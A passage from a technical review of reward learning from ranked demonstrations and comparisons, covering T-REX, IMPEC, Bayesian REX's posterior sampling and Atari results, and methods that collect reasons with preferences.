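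An earlier method by Ibarz and colleagues, which uses 3,400 comparisons collected during training, did better on the games where T-REX did poorly. According to Brown and colleagues, it scored 19 on Pong and 35,000 on Hero, compared with −2 and 0 for T-REX. It also started from much better demonstrations, including one that scored 99,320 on Hero, so its higher scores can't be attributed to the comparisons alone.

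Chen, Toyer and Shkurti tested two standard rules for picking informative pairs of runs to compare and found that they often did no better than a baseline without them. Their method, IMPEC, places each new run in a complete ranking, so one placement compares it with all the earlier runs. It picks the run whose position would most reduce uncertainty about the reward. On a task where the agent has to cross a row of lava, IMPEC's average return was 17.7, against 8.7 for the baseline. It had the highest average return on five of the six tasks. The statistical evidence is weak because each method had only five training runs. The tasks are also grid worlds with little noise in the labels.

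### Keeping many rewards instead of one

T-REX returns a single reward even when many fit the ranking. Bayesian REX, which Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) present in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, draws a large sample of the rewards that fit. It first trains a network to turn each game image into 64 features, then freezes the network and treats the reward as a weighted sum of those features. The probability of a list of weights w, given the ranked runs, is

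P(w | ranking) ∝ P(w) × ∏ exp(βw·Φ_j) / (exp(βw·Φ_i) + exp(βw·Φ_j))

The product covers every pair in which run j ranks above run i. Φ holds a run's feature totals, P(w) is the prior probability of the weights, and β sets how much to trust the labels. The program calculates the feature totals once and reuses them, so it can draw 100,000 samples in about five minutes on a laptop.

To assess a policy, the program calculates its return under every sampled reward and reports the average and the 5th percentile. A low 5th percentile means the policy does badly under some of the rewards that fit the ranking. The table compares policies half-trained on the true score, policies that do nothing, and a policy optimised for the most probable reward.

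| Game and policy | Average predicted return | 5th percentile | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider, best half-trained policy | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 |
| Beam Rider, doing nothing | 102.5 | −1,557 | 0 |
| Breakout, best half-trained policy | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41 |
| Breakout, optimised policy | 98.2 | −370 | 401 |
| Breakout, doing nothing | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Breakout, optimised policy, two more runs ranked | 606.8 | 289.1 | 401 |
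| Breakout, doing nothing, two more runs ranked | −5.0 | −13.5 | 0 |

In Beam Rider, a player who does nothing survives for almost 100,000 steps, so a predicted reward of just 0.001 per step gives it a higher average predicted return than any real player. The percentile reveals this problem. In Breakout, however, the percentile wrongly rated an excellent policy far below one that never released the ball. The best demonstration had scored only 32, and no demonstrator had reached the top layers of bricks. Brown, Coleman and colleagues point out that the ranking was therefore consistent with a goal of hitting only the lower layers.

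They then added one run from the optimised policy, ranked above all the demonstrations, and one run of doing nothing, ranked below them. These two rankings corrected both estimates and raised the optimised policy's low percentile from −370 to 289. The earlier value had fairly reflected the evidence available at the time. Bayesian REX therefore seems more useful for deciding what to ask a person than as the only test of whether a policy is safe to use.

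Bayesian REX also passed a more direct test of intent. People recorded four games of Beam Rider: one played well, one played badly, one in which the player moved and fired but tried not to hit anything, and one in which the player sought out enemy bullets. The average predicted returns were 12.4, 10.7, 8.4 and 6.6 respectively, the same order as the true scores. A reward based only on moving and firing would have rated the third game higher.

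The policies trained with Bayesian REX beat the best demonstration on all five Atari games in the main experiment. T-REX's reward had already extrapolated well on these five games, so the result doesn't show how well the method would work on Hero, Pong or Q\*bert. The sampled rewards also share one set of features. If those features leave out something that matters, every sample will miss it, and the spread between samples won't reveal the omission.

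### Asking for reasons

A judge can also explain a choice. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) introduces ReCouPLe, which collects a reason with each comparison. Its loss encourages the learned preference to depend on the part of the behaviour that the reason describes rather than on other differences between the two runs. The paper reports significantly less confusion between the two than with existing methods. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) presents a related method for language models, which tries to separate what makes a reply good from features such as its length.

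On Reacher, a judge's explanation that one run was better because it ended nearer the target would have been evidence that the learned cost should ignore how fast the arm was spinning. Explanations would help less on Feeding. A judge would mention the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the network already used. The network's error was to score more forward movement as better without limit, and a judge who has never seen the spoon go past the mouth is unlikely to mention that it can go too far.
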